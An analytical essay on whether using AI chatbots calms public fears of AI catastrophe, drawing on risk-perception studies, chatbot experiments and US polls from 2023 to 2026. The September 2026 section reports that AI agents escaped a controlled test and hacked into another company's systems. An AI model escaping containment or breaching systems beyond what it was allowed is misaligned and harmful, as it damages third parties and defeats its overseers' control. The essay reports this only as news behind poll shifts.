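Some people used AI before they heard the warning about it, and others heard the warning first. When the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, fewer than one in five Americans had tried ChatGPT, so most people who heard the warning then had no safe experience to weigh against it. Someone who first hears the argument in 2026 may already have had thousands of useful conversations with AI. If the laboratory result carries over, the same warning will have less effect on that person, even if it is better supported than it was in 2023.

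However, the comparison is as loose as the one with vaccinations, because a chat carries no comparable chance of extinction. A user who understood this would have no reason to discount the warning. The button experiments can't show whether people do discount it.

### Hotels and cafés during a wave of attacks

A wave of terrorist attacks in Israel that began in September 2000 let psychologists compare people who lived with a danger to people who only heard about it. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, compared the number of nights that Israelis and foreign tourists spent in Israeli hotels. In October 2000, the number fell by almost 60% for foreigners and about 10% for Israelis. A year later, it had fallen a further 80% for foreigners, but Israelis were spending 20% more nights in hotels than in October 2000.

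Revenue at Israeli coffee shops rose in 2002 and 2003, even though fatal attacks took place every month until at least October 2003. In a telephone survey of 152 people in Haifa, 40% recalled planning to go to restaurants less often because of the attacks. Of these, 42% had dropped the plan, on average after about a month.

Other explanations are possible. Tourists could easily go to another country, while Israelis who wanted to avoid cafés had to give them up or travel abroad. Some Israelis ate out to support restaurants that had been attacked. Hotels also cut their prices, although domestic visits kept rising after the best offers ended.

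To rule out these explanations, Yechiam and colleagues gave 78 students in Haifa a choice between two gambles that both lost money. The safer one usually cost 2 agorot (less than half a US cent) and at worst 8. The riskier one usually cost 1 but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200. The average losses were almost the same. One group made 100 choices and saw the result of each, with the odds on the screen throughout. Two other groups only read the odds. One divided 100 plays between the gambles, and the other chose one gamble for all 100, much as a tourist decides once whether to make a trip.

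Among those who saw results, 67% took the riskier gamble most of the time, compared with 40% and 41% in the other two groups. This group was about as cautious as the readers on the first choice, but took the riskier gamble more often as they went on, in 58% of choices in the first half and 67% in the second. Only four of them had the large loss, and all four still took the riskier gamble more often than the safer one afterwards.

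*Emotions, risk perceptions and precautionary behavior* reports a similar difference among students at an Israeli campus within range of rocket fire. Students whose homes were outside the rockets' range, and who had little or no experience of attacks, were more likely to take precautions on campus and more pessimistic about continuing their studies there. The students from within range had lived through attacks, so their calm was not due to inexperience.

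Yechiam and colleagues compare the effect to treatments for phobias, in which patients in a safe place face what they fear until the fear subsides. They recommend that people keep going out after an attack, for the sake of the economy. This is good advice when a danger is rare and people exaggerate it. With AI catastrophe, nobody knows whether the public exaggerates the danger, so a calmer public may or may not be better informed.

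### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn little from near-misses, harmless outcomes that were almost disasters, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their studies, students and NASA staff rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, so a manager could take more chances after a near-miss while still giving the same odds of failure.

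A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as one that had almost happened.

AI incidents can easily support both views. During Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot, a safety filter seemed to delete a message about viruses and nuclear codes. One reader might conclude that the filter had worked, and another that a company had released a program whose messages it could delete only after they appeared. The incident was not a near miss for catastrophe, because the chatbot could not have acted on what it wrote. Once AI systems can take actions with serious consequences, a record without disasters may include near misses that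 ended harmlessly only by luck. Users would probably count these as harmless unless someone told them how close they had come to disaster.

### Technologies that did not simply become reassuring

In the 2000s, polls found that most people knew little about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Those who said they knew more were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so some researchers expected the public to become more favourable as it learned more. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and his colleagues tested this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) by giving Americans balanced information about its risks and benefits. The information did not make people more favourable overall. They interpreted it in line with their values, and their opinions became more divided.

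Surveys on AI can show that better-informed people are less worried even if information reassures nobody, because people who like technology are more likely to find out about it.

Familiarity also has different effects on different uses of AI. In *Adopting AI*, Michael Horowitz and colleagues analysed surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. People with more familiarity and expertise were more supportive of every use except weapons. Users of ride-sharing apps, who were used to letting somebody else drive, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. But people were less supportive of AI taking over tasks they were used to doing themselves.

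The finding on weapons is the most relevant to AI catastrophe, because weapons were the only one of the four designed to kill. Familiarity made little difference to support for military uses, and opposition to them grew slightly between the two surveys. However, someone could object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds while thinking them quite reliable, so opposing them is different from expecting them to cause a disaster.

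Using AI may also increase worry about jobs. A bulletin from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, compares heavy and light users of AI at work. It concludes that the workers best placed to dismiss AI as hype are the ones who decide it matters for them personally. Regular use can show workers what AI can do in their own jobs, and if they fear that it will work well, finding it harmless so far won't reassure them.

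### Short conversations in spring 2023

A few experiments have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or not, to test whether using one changes their minds. The earliest, reported in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), took place in April 2023, when many people had still never tried a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

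Participants who had the conversation were less afraid of the chatbot than those who did not, and enjoyed it more. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine. Their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not change, and neither did their hopes for what AI could do for society.

The conversation also gave participants a more critical and realistic view of what the chatbot could do, and they seem to have found it less impressive than they had imagined. This fits poorly with the idea that first-hand use raised concern in 2023 by surprising people with what chatbots could do. However, GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4, and a short chat may not have tested it thoroughly.

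In a smaller study, *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), about 20 students also felt less threatened by AI after a lesson in which they used ChatGPT, and they found the interaction predictable and manageable. But the lesson also taught them about the limits of AI, so using ChatGPT may not alone explain the change. The study also had no comparison group.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked more directly about catastrophe in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. P(doom) usually means someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but the study's scale measured agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 Americans online in June 2023. They randomly assigned one group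 to talk to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before the survey, while the others went straight to the questions.

Most participants disagreed with the statements about doom. The paper's abstract says that the researchers also studied the effect of the conversation, but it gives no result. OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, says that the ten-minute conversation did not significantly change overall attitudes to AI. The only exception it mentions is that people who had just used a chatbot were less interested in talking to another. It gives an average doom score of 3.40 out of 7 for the whole sample but no separate scores for the two groups, so it is weak evidence that the conversation left fears of doom unchanged.

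People who enjoyed technology more had more favourable views of AI's large-scale effects. As with nanotechnology, this doesn't show that familiarity reassured them.

### A British experiment on the threat to humanity

The clearest evidence that using a chatbot can change broad beliefs comes from a British experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the researchers used YouGov to recruit 1,041 working-age people who already had ChatGPT accounts. All participants improved a rude and badly spelled email, judged the persuasiveness of two essays on a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

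Participants then said whether they agreed with several statements, including "AI poses a serious threat to humanity". The table shows the share who agreed. For the two questions about jobs, it shows the share who thought the event was likely in the next five years.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Effect of using ChatGPT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 |
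| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 |
| AI or other technology will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 |

The first four effects were statistically significant, and the effect on the perceived threat to humanity was the largest (95% confidence interval about 4 to 16 points). The researchers had registered the opposite prediction, that using ChatGPT would make attitudes more negative, so they probably didn't search the data for this result.

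The pattern fits the affect heuristic quite well. None of the three tasks gave information about whether AI threatens humanity, but most participants found ChatGPT useful, and the four general opinions all became more favourable by a similar amount. People may have formed a better impression of AI and based each answer on it. The lack of effect on the job questions doesn't count strongly against this, because few people expected to lose their jobs to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

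ChatGPT users became complacent about some things, but they were more supportive of government training for people who want to improve their skills, and placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expected to benefit from AI still worried about those who would not.

The comparison is imperfect because the control group's instructions mentioned AI, telling them not to use ChatGPT. Being barred from a helpful tool during a demanding task might have affected their view of it. The researchers had tried out a group whose instructions did not mention AI, but dropped it because its answers were poorer and many people used ChatGPT anyway.

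"A serious threat to humanity" is also vague. Some people will have thought of extinction, and others of mass unemployment or misinformation. A ten-point effect on this statement might therefore reflect no change in how likely people thought extinction was.

### Five days of conversation

The experiments from 2023 involved a single session, but people become familiar with chatbots over months. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) tested slightly longer exposure. In spring 2025, 52 people recruited from a Singapore university chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday. In another week, they spent the same amount of time keeping a diary. About half, chosen at random, did the chatting week first. All participants answered questions about AI at the end of each week.

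General attitudes to AI hardly differed between the two weeks, averaging 3.37 out of 5 after chatting and 3.40 after keeping the diary. Trust did not differ significantly either. But people rated AI as much more empathetic after chatting (68 out of 100, compared with 52) and somewhat more alive. Chatting can therefore change how people see a chatbot's character without changing their overall opinion of AI.

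However, the design could easily have missed a lasting change. Participants were not surveyed before the experiment, and 27 of the 52 chatted in the first week. If chatting had permanently improved those 27 people's opinion of AI, they would still have held that opinion at the end of the diary week, and the comparison would have shown no difference for them. The study is much better at detecting effects that wear off within days.

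Its measure of "perceived safety" is also less relevant than it sounds, because people only rated their feelings on scales such as anxious to relaxed. The average was 3.5 out of 5 after both weeks.

Longer trials have mostly studied other questions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed people for 21 days and looked at the effect on their relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* describes a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, which measured loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on AI. Asking participants about AI catastrophe at the start and end of either trial would have tested the effect of familiarity much better than a ten-minute chat.

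### What the small experiments could have missed

The British and American results seem to conflict on whether using a chatbot changes broad views of AI. Much of this difference could be due to chance. A ten-point effect on a question with two answers is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is hard to detect in a small sample. The table shows how likely each 2023 experiment was to find a statistically significant effect of that size, assuming that the groups in the first two were equal in size and that their scales were as precise as the British question.

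| Experiment | People | Contact | Chance of detecting the British effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | 220 | One short conversation | About one in three |
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | 402 | At least ten minutes | About one in two |
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 | Three work tasks | About nine in ten |

If using a chatbot reduces broad fears by this amount, we should expect about one of the two smaller experiments to miss the effect, and both easily could. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against a modest one. The true effect may also be smaller than the British estimate, which would make it even harder to detect.

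The kind of contact also differed between the studies. The British participants used a tool that helped them with demanding tasks, while the American participants talked to a chatbot, in some cases one designed mainly as a companion. Getting useful help from AI seems more likely to improve someone's opinion of it than making small talk with it.

Prior exposure to ChatGPT could bias the results in either direction. Everyone in the British sample had an account, but 23% said they never used ChatGPT and only 30% used it weekly. Haslberger and colleagues think their estimate is cautious, since people who already know what ChatGPT can do should react less to using it again. They got similar results when they left out frequent users. But account holders had probably already been surprised by what ChatGPT could do. If first use raises concern by revealing a capability and later use lowers it by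 proving useful, an experiment on account holders would detect only the second effect.

Schmidt and colleagues came closer to observing first encounters and found no rise in fear. But they studied 220 people and used a weaker model, so they could have missed a modest rise.

### From comfort with the tool to beliefs about catastrophe

Comfort with chatbots probably makes people slightly less likely to say that AI threatens humanity. The best experiment found this effect straight after a useful session, and the other experiments were too small to contradict it. But about 39% of the British participants who had just used ChatGPT still called AI a serious threat to humanity.

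This effect would also have made little difference to national opinion in 2023. In a YouGov survey of 34,211 Britons that April and May, 18% said they had ever used ChatGPT. Even if each of them had become 10.2 points less likely to agree, and the change had lasted, national agreement would have fallen by less than two points (0.18 × 10.2 = 1.8). If half the country used chatbots, the same effect would lower agreement by about five points, which is enough to matter in a poll, but a frightening news story could easily hide it.

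Nobody has shown that the effect lasts. Everyone answered within minutes or days of using the chatbot, when its help was fresh in their minds. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that the British study took place when such tools were new and that people's worries about their own jobs may grow as AI becomes more powerful. Its researchers plan follow-up work.

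There is less reason to think that comfort changes people's estimates of the chance of extinction, because none of these experiments is known to have collected such estimates. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes how people facing simple gambles can overestimate the chance of a rare event and still give it little weight in their choices. Similarly, a regular AI user could still believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe while paying less and less attention to it.

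To settle the question, researchers would need to assign people to use or avoid a capable new system for several months, then ask separately how worried they are and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Some participants could do routine tasks while others watched the system do things they had thought impossible, so that researchers could distinguish the effect of growing used to AI from the effect of learning what it can do. By late 2026, people who had never used a chatbot would be hard to find and unrepresentative of the public.

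Until someone runs such a study, it is safest to expect that familiarity reduces people's worry more than it reduces how likely they think catastrophe is. The effect should be strongest for people whose use of AI is routine and helpful, and weakest for people who keep seeing AI do something new.

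## The predictions compared with opinion on AI from 2023 to 2026

Research on risk suggests at least four things that could have happened to concern about AI after the spring of 2023. More than one could have happened, because people may become less afraid and still believe what they learned.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | What polls should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fading with time | Floods, terrorist attacks and repeated gambles | Concern falls within about a year |
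| Calming with use | Habituation and safe experience | Concern falls as more people use chatbots, most of all among regular users |
| Short peaks after incidents | Recency and availability | Concern jumps after alarming news and drops back within months |
| A lasting rise from new information | What people learn by seeing new abilities | Concern stays up after the news moves on, and rises again when AI surprises people |

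Polls can test these predictions only if they ask the same question repeatedly. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys cover a single point in time.

Two American survey series cover most of the period. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race, and the table shows the combined share who are very or somewhat concerned.

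| Date | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | – |
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | – |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | – |
| December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| April 2026 | – | 45% |
| June 2026 | 52% | – |

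### General concern stayed at its 2023 level

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% after its 14-point jump in 2023. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so these small changes could easily be chance. General concern about AI had not faded after three years, whereas the extra road deaths after the September 2001 attacks stopped within about a year.

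The jump in 2023 was smaller than it looks. In December 2022, another 46% of people were equally concerned and excited, and by the next summer that group had shrunk to 36%. The share of people who were at least as concerned as excited rose only from 84% to 88%. Many people with mixed feelings seem to have become more concerned than excited, which could happen with only a modest change of feeling.

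Use of AI grew greatly over the same years. By July 2023, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. In a poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65% used AI tools at least occasionally and 37% did so at least weekly. If using AI calmed people a great deal, general concern should have dropped.

The national figure held steady, but opinion changed considerably within some age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. The remaining groups changed by three points or less. Pew Research Center reports that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that this age group is the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Their growing concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI makes people less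 worried about it.

### Concern about extinction fell and then recovered

Concern about AI ending the human race did fade for a while. It fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults that finished in early December 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers. Polls of this size each have a margin of error of nearly four points, so a difference of about six points or more between two of them is probably real, and this fall was ten points.

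Concern had dropped only three points by November 2023, a change that could be due to chance, and the series has no readings for the following year. It also has none from before ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether 36% was a return to normal or still well above it.

Concern then rose six points between March and June 2025 and was still up in April 2026, at 45%, so simple fading describes only the first 20 months. A single short peak would not normally last ten months. The two higher readings might reflect two separate peaks, but a more lasting recovery is the simpler explanation.

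### Why the two series differ

General concern also covers worries about jobs, schools or scams, and the answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Suppose a man rates his concern at 8 out of 10 and his excitement at 5 in 2023, and two years later his concern has fallen to 5 and his excitement to 3. He is still more concerned than excited, so he gives Pew Research Center the same answer. But if YouGov asks how concerned he is, he might move from "somewhat" to "not very".

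YouGov's respondents can also say they are not sure how concerned they are about extinction, as 18% did in April 2026. By contrast, only 1% of people skipped Pew Research Center's question in June. Some of the change in the extinction series could come from people moving into or out of the "not sure" group.

The samples also differ. YouGov's April 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, about twice that of the other series, so its results should fluctuate more. Pew Research Center began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024. Its figures hardly moved at the time, which suggests the change made little difference.

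Small changes in wording might also affect the answers. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 asked about extinction just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have primed people to worry. YouGov changed its approach in a second poll that month in response to criticism and got about the same result. Early in 2026, YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few months later, 45% were concerned about AI in particular, although the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern because AI is a technology. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason for caution when comparing polls that use different wording.

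### Users, non-users and the young

In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age probably explains some of that gap, because young adults were more worried (60%, compared with 30% of people over 64) and more likely to use AI.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the frequent users were under 30, half of the non-users were over 64, and the rest of each group matched the national average of 46% concern. Age alone would then produce 53% concern among frequent users and 38% among non-users, which would account for 15 of the 26 points between them. People who follow technology news could account for much of the rest, because they both hear more warnings and try more new tools. Some people may have tried a chatbot because a warning made them curious.

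Later polls also count against the idea that using AI raises concern. If a quarter of adults had gone from never using AI to using it often, and use had caused the whole 26-point gap between those groups, national concern should have risen by six or seven points (0.25 × 26 = 6.5). Instead, concern was one point lower in April 2026 than three years earlier. The correlation did not predict how concern changed as use spread, although something else could have lowered concern in the meantime.

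There is also little sign that knowing about AI or working in technology reassures people. In the December 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. YouGov found that 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, almost the same share as among everyone else. Neither comparison measures months of routine use, and people can be wrong about how much they know.

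The best hint of a calming effect comes from comparing age groups on the two questions.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2023 | More concerned than excited, June 2026 | Concerned about extinction, April 2023 | Concerned about extinction, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 42% | 55% | 60% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 30% | 44% |

Young adults became more worried about AI in daily life and, if these polls are right, less worried that it would end humanity. We would expect this if regular use made them more aware of a threat to their careers but less afraid of AI itself.

 

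This evidence is limited, however, because each age group in the extinction polls contained only a few hundred people, and Monmouth University found the opposite age pattern in January 2023. Calming also can't explain why people over 64 became more worried.

About half of adults have taken up AI since 2023, so an effect as large as the one in the British experiment with ChatGPT would have lowered national concern by only about five points. Other influences changed concern by more than that, so the effect would have been easy to miss. The polls rule out a strong calming effect but not a weak one.

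People do seem more comfortable with AI in their own lives than in society. In April 2026, YouGov found that 46% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on themselves. In a study for Clearer Thinking, a site about reasoning and decisions, Travis M. found that only 2.4% of American participants worried more about themselves than about society. People can observe their own use of AI directly but learn about its effects on a whole country mostly from others.

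### September 2026

In September 2026, Americans heard unusually alarming news about AI. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems before either company knew about it. A researcher at Anthropic resigned over the long-term danger to humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development.

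Several polls that month found widespread fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September. In that poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

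The 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll is 28 points higher than the 45% in April, but differences between the two polls account for much of that gap. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding the undecided from both polls, concern was 54% in April and 74% in September, a gap of 20 points. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with than the claim that it will end the human race.

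Answers to repeated poll questions changed much less. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. General concern was already high before the news. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while 51% used it for research.

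Almost everyone learned about the escape and the resignation from descriptions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. People's own experience of AI was much less dramatic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a gap between most people, who find AI only modestly useful, and many of those who build it, who fear it could destroy humanity.

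People who hear about a danger from others have to decide whether to believe them. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Although rogue agents were in the headlines, Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves.

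It is still unclear whether September was a short peak. On 8 October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Worry was evidently still widespread, but one poll can't show whether it was rising or falling. To test the prediction properly, pollsters would need to repeat September's questions several months later, ideally after a quiet spell.

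### A new political divide

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI catastrophe, but by September 2026 liberals were more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

The liberal and conservative figures also give a rough estimate of national concern in September 2026, when they averaged 52.5%. In 2023, their average was 43.5%, close to the national results of 43% and 46%. In April 2026, though, independents were less worried than either party, which put the national figure about five points below the average of the two parties. Depending on which pattern held, national concern in September was probably between 47% and 53%, at or slightly above its level in April 2023.

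The divide appears to be recent. In data from October 2025, Travis M. found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. The table compares later polls, though some group people by ideology and others by party or vote.

| Date | Question | On the left | On the right | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
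| April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 52% (Democrats) | 48% (Republicans) | 4 |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% (Democrats) | 29% (Republicans) | 24 |

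The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Part of the jump from 4 points to 17 may come from measuring liberals instead of Democrats, because liberals are a more distinct group.

One likely cause is that people on each side trust different speakers. President Trump dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed slowing down, which gave his supporters a reason to discount the danger. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, tried the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet respondents supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

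The split between liberals and conservatives is also a clue to why concern rose after 2023. Both groups can use the same chatbots and see the same abilities, so if first-hand use had caused the rise, we would expect concern to grow in both, unless liberals used AI much more or drew different lessons from it. Warnings and news reports depend on trust, so they can easily raise concern in one group but not the other.

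General concern shifted along party lines earlier. In a Pew Research Center analysis reposted by the blog prorevnews (2026), the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. The two changes largely cancelled out in the national figure. Some Republicans may have become less concerned once their party controlled AI policy. But concern among Democrats had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, so party loyalty can't fully explain the changes.

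### Jobs, news and better models

Worry about jobs explains the changes in general concern about AI better than any other proposed explanation. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The table shows how that expectation and general concern changed in each age group.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
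|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% (+12) | 39% to 55% (+16) |
| 30–49 | 66% to 74% (+8) | 47% to 51% (+4) |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% (+5) | 59% to 59% (0) |
| 50–64 | 69% to 72% (+3) | 56% to 47% (−9) |

The more a group's expectation of job losses grew, the more its general concern grew. With four groups, the order would match exactly in both columns by chance only once in 24 times. Something else, such as a gloomier view of the economy among the young, could still have caused both increases.

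In April 2026, 74% of respondents told YouGov that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and another 13% were unsure. But 36% of employed respondents were at least somewhat concerned about it happening to them. Users can see what AI does with their own kind of work, and they hear forecasts about the rest.

Worry about jobs is a weaker explanation for concern about extinction. A woman who fears for her career has no direct reason to tell a pollster that AI may end the human race, although a bad impression of the technology could affect both answers. Views on jobs also differ by politics. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The divide over extinction may therefore be part of a wider difference in how liberals and conservatives feel about AI.

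Continuing news could explain why concern about extinction recovered after 2024. If so, the low poll readings of December 2024 and March 2025 should fall in a period with fewer alarming stories, and concern should drop again when coverage does. Monthly counts of news stories would help test this, but polls several months apart would miss most of the short-term changes in concern.

The remaining possibility is that AI kept improving, so users never had time to get used to any one version of it. Each new model would then renew the lasting rise in concern that comes from new information. The steady general series and the recovery of the extinction series both fit this explanation. But people who had learned that AI was improving quickly should also expect it to be much better in ten years, and in April 2026 most Americans did not seem to expect that.

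YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 activities, both now and a decade from now. For translation, 47% thought AI was already better and 45% thought it would be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Driving had one of the larger increases, from 14% to 22%. Across all 22 activities, the share who rated AI above professionals was only about four points higher for the future than for the present.

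These answers are hard to reconcile with a public alarmed by the speed of progress, at least before that summer's events. However, they seem to conflict with another result from the same poll, in which 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually. Many Americans may accept that claim in general without applying it to any particular job, much as they can call extinction likely and still leave AI off their list of important issues.
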